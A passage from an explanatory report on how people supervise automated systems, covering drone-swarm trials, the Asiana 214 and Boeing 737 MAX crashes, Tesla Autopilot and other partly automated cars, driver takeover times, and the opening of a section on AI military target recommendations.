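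Other people also watched for safety hazards, changed batteries, restarted the communications system and told the commander which tasks to issue, work that a lone operator would have had to do. The robots were cheap, at roughly $750 to $3,900 each, and the wheeled ones stopped and waited when they finished. A robot can stand idle for five minutes with little loss, but a missile in flight cannot wait that long for a new target. In fan-out terms, the swarm had a long neglect time.

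The kind of vehicle probably mattered as well. Adams told IEEE Spectrum that earlier research pointing to low limits had focused on ground robots, which often meet more obstacles, such as kerbs, than drones do. On the visitors' day, 81 of the 91 real robots were drones. The drones still got in each other's way when dozens took off together, and clearing those blockages helped overload the commander.

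The commanders hardly had to identify anything, which is perhaps the most important difference for military use. The markers carried printed codes that a simple camera could read, and the software looked up what each code represented. Real buildings have no such labels, and Adams and colleagues acknowledge that less reliable recognition could increase the commander's workload. They had tried live video in earlier exercises, but found it of little use outdoors because the images were poor and the connections unreliable. The trials therefore provide little evidence about whether one person could also make the kind of judgement that the crews of Vincennes and the Patriot batteries got wrong, or check targets proposed by AI.

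The fan-out formula also treats the vehicles as independent, but wind or a network fault can affect dozens of them at once. A commander who can normally leave them alone for minutes may then have no time to deal with each one. On 17 November, in gusts of up to 28 miles an hour, drones of one model began falling out of the sky almost as soon as they launched. The commander's display was not receiving their positions, so he could not order them back until he fixed the connection, about six minutes after the launch. His colleague said they were "flying blind" during another failure, when the display was at least half a minute behind the robots.

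## Airliner automation: Asiana 214 and the Boeing 737 MAX

Few of the operators described so far had the advantages of an airline crew, in which at least two pilots watch the same instruments and train regularly in a simulator. Even so, on the clear morning of 6 July 2013, the three pilots in the cockpit of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 let their Boeing 777 slow and sink until it struck a seawall at San Francisco. They believed the autothrottle was maintaining their speed. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after false sensor readings caused an automatic function to push their noses down repeatedly.

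The 777's automation worked as designed. On the 737 MAX, a sensor gave false readings, and the function that used them had little protection against such an error. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond correctly if the function activated by mistake.

### How the 777's autothrottle controls speed

A pilot can correct a loss of airspeed by adding thrust or by lowering the nose. On the 777, the autopilot raises and lowers the nose while the autothrottle moves the thrust levers, and the selected mode determines which one controls the speed. In vertical speed mode, the autopilot holds a chosen rate of descent and the autothrottle adjusts thrust to hold the speed. In flight level change mode, the autopilot holds the speed by raising or lowering the nose, and the autothrottle supplies the thrust for a climb or descent to the altitude the pilot has set.

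The autothrottle also has a mode called HOLD, in which its motors disengage and the thrust levers stay where the pilot leaves them. Cox explains in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that Boeing added this mode for flexibility. In older models, pilots had to switch the autothrottle off to make a brief thrust adjustment. Cox investigated the Asiana crash for the NTSB and writes that the automation "worked exactly as designed".

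Another feature, wake-up, guards against low speed. If the speed stays below a threshold for one second, the autothrottle engages by itself and restores the selected speed. Wake-up does not work in HOLD, because the autothrottle already counts as engaged. It does work when the autothrottle is off, according to Business Insurance's *US investigators propose review of flight controls after Asiana crash*. A pilot who had switched the autothrottle off therefore had more protection against low speed than one who had left it on in HOLD. In its submission to the safety board, Asiana complained of inconsistent logic, according to AIN's *Asiana Critical of Boeing 777's Autothrottle Design* (2014).

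### Asiana 214: from a high approach to an idle descent

The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was converting to the 777 and had flown it for 33.5 hours. The captain beside him knew the aircraft well but was on his first flight as an instructor. A relief first officer watched from a seat behind them. The radio beam that normally guides aircraft down to that runway was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent by eye, with help from the cockpit displays and lights beside the runway.

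A controller asked the pilots to keep their speed at 180 knots until five miles from the runway. They descended too slowly and were about 400 feet too high at five miles. The trainee then set the altitude selector to 3,000 feet, the height to which he would climb if he had to abandon the landing. This was a normal step, but the aircraft was already below 3,000 feet. Investigators believed the trainee forgot this setting within a minute (Rosenkrans, 2015, *Lasting Impact*).

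The flight recorders captured each mode change. The times below come from the NTSB's accident report, which Albright quotes at length in *Case Study: Asiana Airlines 214*.

| Local time | What the pilots did | Autothrottle mode | Effect on thrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:23:57 | Selected vertical speed mode | Speed (SPD) | Adjusts to hold the selected speed |
| 11:26:25 | Selected flight level change | Thrust (THR) | Increases for a climb to 3,000 feet |
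| 11:26:28 | Disconnected the autopilot and began pulling back the thrust levers | THR | Falls as the pilot overrides the autothrottle |
| 11:26:33 | Brought the levers to idle | HOLD | Stays at idle |
| 11:26:43 | Turned off the trainee's flight director but not the instructor's | HOLD | Stays at idle |
| 11:27:43 | Pushed the levers forward | HOLD, then THR | Increases, too late |

Selecting flight level change was a mode error. The trainee wanted a quick descent with the engines at idle, and he would have got one if the selected altitude had been below the aircraft. When the aircraft began to climb instead, he pulled the thrust levers back. He expected the autothrottle to take over again once he had finished, but pulling them back had put it in HOLD.

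The word HOLD appeared in green on a display in front of each pilot, and the system highlighted the change for ten seconds, but nobody noticed. The trainee had not called out when he selected flight level change, although the airline's procedures required him to, and the instructor was busy setting the flaps at that moment.

The crew then unknowingly came close to restoring speed control. A flight director shows pilots how to steer, and each captain had his own switch for it. With the autopilot disconnected, turning both switches off would have returned the autothrottle to speed mode, which would have held the 137 knots they wanted. Asiana pilots had an informal practice of turning both off and then turning the instructor's back on, but this crew never had both off at once. The NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides on the investigation, notes that Boeing's pilot manuals did not mention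 this way of resetting the mode.

At 500 feet, the height at which Asiana required a stable approach, the aircraft was at its target speed of 137 knots and almost on the correct path. But it was still slowing and was about to drop below the path. It was descending at 1,200 feet a minute instead of about 700, and its engines were turning at 24% when they should have been at about 56%. The trainee saw from the runway lights that he was getting low and pulled up the nose. He still expected the autothrottle to hold the speed, so he did not add thrust, and the aircraft slowed further.

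The instructor took about 17 seconds to notice the low speed, and the trainee took at least 24. The crew pushed the thrust levers forward 28 seconds after the speed had dropped below 137 knots. By then the aircraft was at about 90 feet and could no longer climb away. Three of the 291 passengers died.

The wake-up feature would have acted earlier if it had been available. Its threshold with landing flaps was 124 knots, eight knots below the reference landing speed of 132. The recorders showed 130 knots at 11:27:24 and 122 knots seven seconds later, so the speed probably fell below 124 at about 11:27:29. If the feature took one more second to engage, it would have begun adding thrust about 13 seconds before the instructor did.

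An alert sounded at 124 feet, but Boeing had designed it to warn of an approaching stall at cruising altitude, where a crew has more room to recover. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) recommends a different alert for landing that accounts for altitude and engine response time.

### Why three pilots missed it

The NTSB concluded that the crash probably happened because the crew mismanaged the descent, unintentionally deactivated the speed control, monitored the speed inadequately and abandoned the landing too late. Contributing factors included fatigue, the trainee's inadequate preparation for visual approaches and the instructor's inadequate supervision. The board also found that Boeing's documents and Asiana's training did not adequately describe the complex automation, which made a mode error more likely.

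Some of these problems began before the crew selected flight level change. Boeing's test pilots later flew the approach in a simulator, starting from the point where the Asiana crew had begun their final descent. *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) reports that they could not stabilise the approach by 500 feet without descending faster than the airline allowed. The Asiana crew should have gone around at that height, and the autothrottle did not prevent them from doing so. Industry figures cited by the NTSB suggest that this error is common, with crews continuing about 97% of unstable approaches to a landing.

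Asiana's policy was to use as much automation as possible, and its pilots usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet. The trainee had never flown a visual approach in the 777 without the radio beam outside a simulator, and he told investigators that he found the prospect stressful. He also never adjusted the trim after disconnecting the autopilot, so he was already pulling the control column with a force of 15 to 20 pounds at the correct speed. This made him less likely to feel the extra pull needed as the aircraft slowed.

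Like the trainee, many of the 777 pilots whom Cox and his colleagues interviewed did not know that the autothrottle could become dormant in HOLD. Boeing's operations manual was unclear about this, the training slides left it out, and the simulator exercise on wake-up did not show when the feature would fail. One Asiana instructor had run into the problem several times and warned his students about it, including, he said, the trainee. But the airline never added his warning to its manuals, and the trainee apparently did not remember the one remark in class.

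The Asiana trainee may have misunderstood the automation partly because he had been flying the 777 for only three weeks. William Bramble, the NTSB's human performance investigator, cited a 2012 study in which 60% of pilots said they did not feel comfortable with their understanding of the automation until they had flown the aircraft in service for about three months. They estimated that they had learned about 42% of what they knew about it on the job. The NTSB also cited research in which pilots frequently failed to notice mode changes on the display, especially unexpected ones, so the display alone was unlikely to correct the trainee's misunderstanding.

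Albright is sceptical of blaming reliance on automation. He stresses weak knowledge of the 777's systems, poor visual flying, and a culture of deference at Korean airlines, which he thinks made the other pilots reluctant to correct a senior captain. Bramble described something closer to the reverse, with the trainee more deferential than usual and the instructor initiating more of the actions. Non-Korean pilots also misunderstood HOLD.

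Stephen Boyd, a manager at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told the NTSB's hearing about a test flight in the Boeing 787, which has a similar cockpit. An FAA test pilot had selected flight level change and then interrupted it to avoid other traffic, which left the autothrottle in a hold mode. He saw the speed falling but did not intervene at first, because he expected the autothrottle's wake-up function to engage. When it did not, he added thrust himself. According to KQED, US and European regulators had warned Boeing about the problem before the Asiana crash.

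The test pilot's experience helps to separate the interaction failure from the crew's other failings. He had the same false belief as the Asiana pilots, which shows that a competent pilot could make that mistake, but he was watching the airspeed. The Asiana pilots had an airspeed display, a view of the runway and 28 seconds in which to push two levers, so Cox found their inaction hard to understand. Asiana itself accepted that the crew had failed to monitor the speed. The interaction failure explains why the pilots thought they could attend to other things, but it only partly excuses how long they did so.

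777s had flown with such autothrottles for 18 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilots failed to monitor airspeed and altitude, NTSB says* (2014). A defender of the design could cite this record, which shows that crews nearly always catch the loss of speed control or never encounter it. Crews may still not understand it, because a pilot who watches the speed and adds thrust in time may never learn that the autothrottle would not have done so.

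The NTSB asked the FAA to require better training on the autothrottle, including a demonstration of when it does not protect against low speed. It also asked for a special review of how the 777 controls airspeed, to make present and future systems more intuitive. Training would help pilots remember that wake-up does not work in HOLD. They would not have needed to remember this if Boeing had made wake-up work in that mode, but the change might also have taken away some of the manual control that Boeing created the mode to provide.

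### The 737 MAX: what MCAS did and what the crews faced

The 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) was high. If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls. Boeing's remedy included software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

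The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how the original version of MCAS worked. It moved the stabiliser when a pilot was flying by hand, the flaps were fully retracted and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold. A high reading from either of the aircraft's two sensors was enough. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with trim switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds after they released the switches. To prevent this, they had to disconnect the electric trim with two cutout switches and then trim the aircraft by hand.

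On 29 October 2018, the captain's angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the first officer's. As the aircraft lifted off from Jakarta, the captain's control column began to shake, which normally warns of a stall. His airspeed and altitude readings also differed from the first officer's. The crew asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and later its speed. When they retracted the flaps, the stabiliser pushed the nose down for ten seconds. They corrected it, but five seconds later the stabiliser pushed the nose down again.

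The crew extended the flaps again for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive, and then retracted them. In the next six minutes, MCAS activated more than 20 times. The crew countered each activation, but only partly in the last few. All 189 people on board died.

On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had encountered the same error of about 20 degrees. After several activations, they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose down, and the captain set the cutout switches. He tried restoring the power, but the problem returned almost at once, so he switched it off again. The crew completed the flight with manual trim. Afterwards, the captain told an engineer about the speed and altitude alerts and a warning light. The NTSB's account of what he told the engineer does not mention the trim.

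On 7 November 2018, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and instructed pilots to set the cutout switches and leave them there. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, and the reading from the captain's angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the other sensor's. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain partly corrected this about three seconds later. MCAS activated again and he corrected it again. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and apparently set them.

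The aircraft was still out of trim, so the pilots had to keep pulling back to hold it level. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder logged two brief electric trim commands, which suggests that someone had turned the trim's power back on. Five seconds later, MCAS activated for the last time. All 157 people on board died.

The accident crews countered the stabiliser's movement, the Lion Air crew more than 20 times. They had much more trouble identifying the problem early and isolating it while the aircraft was still easy to control. The Ethiopian captain first corrected the movement about 12 seconds after it began. By then he already faced a shaking control column, a master caution alert and conflicting speed and altitude readings.

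### The simulator tests without the other alarms

Before regulators approve an airliner, its manufacturer classifies each possible failure by severity, and the severity determines how strict the requirements for equipment, procedures and training are. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", which is below "hazardous" and "catastrophic" and implies reduced control or extra work for the crew.

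The rating depended on how the pilots would respond. Boeing assumed that they would readily recognise the movement, be able to counter it without exceptional skill or strength, take "immediate" action to relieve the forces on the controls and follow memorised procedures. It expected them to treat a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser, for which the 737 already had a procedure. These assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models.

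Boeing also tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt heavier controls and watched the nose drop. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to assess their response regardless of the underlying cause. However, it did not simulate a false angle-of-attack reading, which would also have made the control column shake and triggered alerts for conflicting speed and altitude readings.

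The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect the pilots' response. It found that neither Boeing's safety assessment nor its simulator tests had evaluated the combined effect of the alerts. The board relied on preliminary accident reports and did not claim that the alerts alone explained the crews' actions. It also mentioned training, previous experience and the design of the system.

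As with the Patriot crews, the remaining risk depended on how many of the machine's errors the operators would catch. If Boeing assumed that nearly every crew would respond correctly and in time, it could accept more frequent unwanted activations. In the flights the NTSB examined, one of the three crews saved the aircraft. Three flights are far too few to measure the true success rate, and the crews did not all have the same information, but the result gives good reason to doubt that the rate was close to 100%. The simulator tests could not establish that rate either, because they measured the response to an easier version of the emergency.

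The way the trim moved may also have misled the crews. Boeing had based its reasoning on continuous movement, but MCAS stopped when a pilot used the trim switches and started again after five seconds. Pilots could easily think they had just corrected the problem. The NTSB did not test that explanation, but it fits what happened on the earlier Lion Air flight, where the crew noticed the automatic trim only after several activations.

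### Was MCAS simply a bad design?

It is reasonable to argue that these accidents had little to do with how the pilots and the aircraft interacted. MCAS could act on a false reading from one sensor even when the aircraft's other sensor disagreed, and it could keep acting after a pilot had opposed it. If it had compared the sensors and ignored both when they disagreed, it would have stayed inactive on all three flights, however confusing the other alerts were. Boeing's later software update added layers of protection.

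The objection is correct about the cheapest way to prevent the accidents. The false reading was a malfunction, and letting one sensor control such a powerful function was poor design. MCAS worked as designed only in the sense that it responded to a high reading as its specification required.

But Boeing considered the design acceptable because it assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would stop an unwanted activation. A manufacturer that relies on pilots as a safeguard needs to show that they can recognise the failure and respond in time, just as it would need to show that a backup sensor worked. The case is still partly an interaction failure, because the crews received several alerts, none of which identified the stabiliser as the most urgent problem, and had seconds between activations to work it out.

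Simultaneous alerts would also have remained a hazard without MCAS, because modern aircraft systems share data and one bad sensor can set off alerts in several of them. The NTSB compared the two 737 MAX accidents with the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, when an Airbus A330 crashed in the Atlantic after its speed probes became blocked. French investigators found that a succession of failure messages had not helped the crew diagnose the problem quickly or find the right procedure. That aircraft had a different manufacturer and no MCAS, so comparing two angle-of-attack sensors would not have helped.

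The failure in the interaction between pilots and automation is easier to isolate in the Asiana case, because no component broke. On the 737 MAX, better engineering would have prevented the problem the crews faced. But the 737 MAX is the more serious warning for certification, because regulators had accepted an untested assumption about pilots as part of the argument that the aircraft was safe.

### How certification has changed since 2019

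The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. The most direct was that manufacturers who assume pilots will respond to a failure immediately and correctly should consider every alert that could accompany it, both for the 737 MAX and for all other airliners certified in the United States. Where pilots might respond differently, manufacturers should change the design, the procedures or the training. The board also wanted validated methods for testing these assumptions, and cockpit systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first.

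A 2002 study by the FAA and industry had already acknowledged that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. A federal regulation requires alerts to be intelligible when several occur together, but the NTSB found that the FAA's guidance let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond correctly and gave no clear direction on how to account for multiple alerts.

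Much of the later work on methods has come from a trade body, the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA). Its working group on cockpit human factors reviewed the recommendations that followed the 737 MAX accidents. GAMA (2023) lists assumptions about crews, response times and the choice of representative pilots among its main topics. In December 2024, the group published a method for predicting pilots' errors, according to GAMA's *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group*. The method covers how to identify possible errors, assess their severity and validate the results.

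Regulatory material has moved in the same direction. IFAIRWORTHY's *Human Factors Consideration in Aircraft and System Functional Hazard Assessments* describes a certification memorandum for large aeroplanes that gives applicants a structured way to validate their assumptions about crews, including how pilots recognise and diagnose failures, which existing guidance covered incompletely. In the United States, the FAA's *N 8110.120* defines handling problems that would break the rules without added flight-control software, as well as the safety assessments for such systems.

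The most recent of these documents, GAMA's *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (December 2025), gives manufacturers a step-by-step method for choosing pilots for certification tests. It is industry guidance, so it does not bind manufacturers by itself, but the choice of pilots can decide a test's result. A company test pilot who knows how a system works, and perhaps which failure is coming, may respond within seconds. A test would be harder to pass with an airline pilot who had been flying the aircraft for only three weeks, provided the simulator also produced every alarm that the real failure would set off.

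## Partly automated cars that need a watching driver

Anyone with a driving licence can buy a partly automated car, and drivers often supervise the automation alone, without an airline pilot's training. The car is a supervised autonomous system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road and takes over whenever the car meets something it cannot handle. The engineering body SAE International calls this Level 2 on its scale of driving automation.

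The driver may get no request to take over, because the system cannot warn of an obstacle, such as a stopped vehicle, that it has failed to recognise. The driver has to see the obstacle, realise that the car is not slowing down, and brake.

### Why drivers stop watching

Bainbridge argued that people are poor at monitoring a process that rarely goes wrong, and experience on the road makes this worse. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes how drivers learn which situations the car can manage, such as a straight road with little traffic, and may then stop paying attention in those situations. Many uneventful trips can weaken the effect of a warning in the owner's manual.

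The board cites a survey in which owners of partly automated cars from three manufacturers said they were more likely to do other things while the system was on, and believed this was safer than doing them while driving manually. Depending on the manufacturer, 12% to 52% felt comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving. These are owners' own reports, but a separate study of drivers on the road is consistent with them. Drivers spent considerably more time on other activities with a later system that steered for longer without interruption than with an earlier one from the same company, so improving the steering can make drivers supervise it less well.

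### What NHTSA found in 956 Autopilot crashes

Tesla's Autopilot combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that keeps a distance from the vehicle in front. In August 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating it after Teslas had struck emergency vehicles at the scenes of earlier accidents. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the case, investigators reviewed 956 crashes. They set aside 489, mostly because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or the crash was unrelated to the investigation. The other 467 fell into three patterns:

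| Pattern | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road, and left its lane | 145 | 0 |
| The driver's steering switched off Autosteer, apparently by accident, and the car left the road | 111 | 0 |

Many of the frontal crashes were avoidable. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that investigators could determine how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard in 109 of them. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, including 19 in which it would have been visible for at least ten. In 135 incidents with usable records of the driver's response, 82% of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

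These drivers had passed the car's attention checks. Autopilot inferred attention from force on the steering wheel, which is weak evidence that someone is looking at the road. Drivers could also pass the check with little contact. Before a fatal 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes and had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

The 111 steering crashes resemble the mode confusion aboard Asiana 214. A driver who turned the wheel hard enough cancelled Autosteer but left the cruise control running. Because the car still held its speed, the driver could easily believe it was still steering. In 43 of the 55 cases that NHTSA analysed in detail, the car crashed less than five seconds after the override. Other manufacturers' systems paused their steering when the driver turned the wheel and then resumed by themselves, but Autopilot resisted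 the driver's input and then switched Autosteer off, which NHTSA thought could discourage drivers from taking part in the steering.

NHTSA called Tesla "an industry outlier" because its system had weak checks on drivers yet let them use it so freely. Autosteer and the cruise control had mostly worked as Tesla designed them to. The exceptions are harder to classify, because a car that fails to recognise an obstacle may be working within its stated limits or may have a fault, and the published totals do not separate the two.

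The totals also don't show whether Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall. Tesla said it had recorded one crash for every 4.85 million miles with Autopilot in late 2022 and one for every 1.4 million miles without it, according to EV inFocus' *Timetable for more affordable Tesla slips further*. But Tesla largely receives data on crashes in which airbags or similar devices fire, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that police report. Drivers also tend to use Autopilot on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile whoever is driving. NHTSA based its finding of a defect on a pattern of crashes that attentive drivers would have avoided, rather than on a simple comparison of rates.

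### The recall and the inquiry into whether it worked

On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled just over two million cars for a software update. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer* acknowledges that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". The update made alerts more prominent and added checks for drivers using Autosteer off controlled-access highways. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would lose access to Autosteer, according to the recall text that AutoInformed reproduced.

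Tesla also offered a new setting that starts Autopilot with a single pull of the control stalk. According to a letter from NHTSA to the company, an accidental steering override in this setting switches off both Autosteer and cruise control. This prevents the confusing state in which cruise control stays on without Autosteer, but only for drivers who choose the setting.

NHTSA opened a second inquiry on the day it closed the first. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes after the update that fell into the same three patterns, none with a recorded injury. The agency's preliminary tests of updated cars had also raised concerns, and Tesla had confirmed that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. By January 2026 almost 99% of the recalled cars had the software, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but the inquiry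 concerns what drivers do with the updated cars.

Regulators have since turned to Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which is also Level 2. Ott (2026) reported in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that by December 2025 NHTSA was examining 62 complaints of cars breaking traffic laws, for example by running red lights. Many drivers in accidents said they had received no warning before the car behaved erratically.

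Another investigation concerns nine crashes in fog and other poor conditions. Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) reports that NHTSA escalated it in March 2026, which could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars. The software had not alerted drivers quickly because its cameras did not detect the hazards. Tesla said newer software would have prevented three of the nine crashes. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified further deaths in federal records, but redactions in those records limit what anyone can conclude about the system's role.

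### How long a takeover takes

A car travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) covers 90 metres while its driver takes three seconds to take over. Hard braking at 7 metres per second squared then takes another 30²/(2 × 7), or 64 metres, for a total of 154. In many of the Autopilot crashes, the hazard was visible for five seconds, in which a car at this speed covers 150 metres. A driver who was already watching and reacted in 1.5 seconds would stop with about 40 metres to spare. One who needed three seconds would not quite stop in time, even if an alarm had sounded the moment the hazard came into view.

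Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over. The mean in individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they were holding a phone or tablet.

The time drivers take to resume control varies widely, even within one experiment. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a motorway simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. The median was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and 6.1 for those who had been reading, but individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Some of the slow drivers were probably taking their time because nothing threatened them, so these figures show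 how long a comfortable handover can take but are a poor guide to emergencies.

If a designer allows only the mean time for taking control, slower drivers won't have enough. Suppose five drivers need 2, 2, 2, 3 and 6 seconds, a mean of 3 seconds. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 90 metres in that time. If it gives a warning 90 metres before an obstacle, the slowest driver would need another 90 metres just to take control, and none of the five would have room to brake to a stop. A safer design allows the time within which, for example, 99% of drivers respond, and adds the braking distance.

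Some drivers miss the first warning. In 2018 Ford had more than 40 people drive a Cadillac with General Motors' hands-free system, and 80% did not notice the first flashing-light warning to take the wheel, although they noticed later warnings. In a 2019 test of Ford's own prototype, 10% did not respond to the initial prompts. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*, which draws on Ford's internal documents, also reports that 60% wrongly believed the prototype would bring the car back if it left its lane. Ford replied that it had improved the displays before launch and that nearly all test drivers understood the critical features after one session.

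These experiments mostly measure how drivers respond when the car asks them to take over, but in many of the Autopilot crashes, the driver first had to notice that they needed to act.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. Unlike a Tesla owner, the person behind the wheel was paid to supervise the car. The NTSB's 2019 report found that the sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software labelled her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle at different times, but never as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her previous path, so it could not reliably predict where she was going.

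Uber's software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber's engineers had built in this delay to prevent violent braking for false alarms, and they relied on the operator to intervene if the danger was real. But the car did not alert the operator during that second, and a warning sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving.

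The operator had been looking at her phone. The NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. An attentive operator could probably have avoided the collision. The perception software was badly designed for the task and the operator was negligent, but the suppressed braking was also an interaction failure, because the design relied on the operator to respond within one second and did not alert her when that second began. Prosecutors charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment, but did not charge Uber, so the blame again fell mainly on the operator.

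### BlueCruise and the driver-facing camera

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved highways and uses a camera to check where they are looking. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at night, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked.

In the first crash, in San Antonio, Texas, the car was going nearly 75 mph. Ford had designed its cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles above 65 mph, because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car and brake unnecessarily. The owner's manual did not mention this limit. A separate emergency braking system was on, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect such systems to respond with enough confidence in those conditions. The driver was therefore the only dependable safeguard against hitting a stopped car.

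The driver spent four of the last five seconds looking at the central screen, probably at navigation directions. His three glances at the road lasted 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The monitoring system classified him as attentive throughout because it warned drivers only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. The system worked as designed, but its definition of attention was too loose to be useful.

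The second crash, in Philadelphia, has more to do with negligence. The driver was impaired by alcohol and travelling at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. Newsday reported in March 2026 that she was awaiting trial for homicide while driving under the influence. The NTSB thought she had probably been using a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had another driver hold a phone in the same place, the camera system recorded him as looking through the windscreen while he was looking at the phone.

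The NTSB still considers a camera an improvement on steering-wheel force alone, because it observes the driver's gaze directly. Its usefulness depends heavily on the rule the software uses to decide when to warn the driver. To earn top marks from Euro NCAP, a car must warn a driver who looks away for three seconds, or for ten seconds in total within any 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets that count. The NTSB estimated that the San Antonio driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of the 30 seconds before the crash, so a car built to this standard would probably have given him an additional warning. It is less certain that he would have heeded it, because BlueCruise had already warned him 29 seconds and eight seconds before the crash, and he had gone back to the screen.

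A driver can also look at a hazard without acting. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track until it approached a stationary car or a large bag that it would not avoid. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of them (28%) still crashed while looking at the object. Some had expected the car to avoid it, which a camera could not have detected from the direction of their gaze.

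This evidence supports using cameras to detect visual distraction, but it does not show how many crashes they prevent. The NTSB has asked NHTSA to require better monitoring in the United States, while the European Union requires distraction warnings in all new cars from July 2026. The NTSB also wants manufacturers to design systems that keep drivers involved. It cites research in which systems that let drivers share the steering kept them more engaged but held the lane less precisely. Buyers may see the less precise steering as a defect.

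### Whether telling drivers is enough

Tesla has argued to regulators and in court that it repeatedly tells drivers the car cannot drive itself and they must be ready to intervene. Ford likewise says that BlueCruise is not fully autonomous, and that its technology is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention. The argument has some force, because a driver who watches a film at 70 mph has ignored a plain instruction, and most people know that doing so is dangerous.

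But Ford's claim depends on drivers paying attention, and the evidence shows that many do not. NHTSA answered Tesla by treating the misuse as foreseeable. In its view, a manufacturer that can predict that ordinary drivers will stop watching should provide controls strong enough to keep them engaged, and Autopilot's controls were too weak. The agency also thought that the name "Autopilot" invited drivers to trust the system too much, whereas rivals used words such as "assist".

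This does not relieve drivers of their duty. In January 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said of today's systems, "you're driving". In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami decided a case about a Tesla that had killed a young woman in Florida six years earlier. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone with Autopilot on and his foot on the accelerator. The jury held him two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

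## AI target recommendations and the time to check them

The time an officer has to check a target proposed by AI depends on how many proposals arrive and how much checking commanders require. The system itself sets no time limit, whereas a driver who supervises a partly automated car may have only a few seconds to notice a stopped vehicle. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine quoted an Israeli officer who said he had spent about 20 seconds on each person an AI system had marked for assassination in Gaza. The Israeli military denies that AI identifies militants for it and says analysts examine every target independently.

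### From data to a proposed target

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and suggests an answer, which a person can accept or reject. Ukraine's forces, for example, use Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to combine battlefield sensor data and recommend actions, according to *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026).

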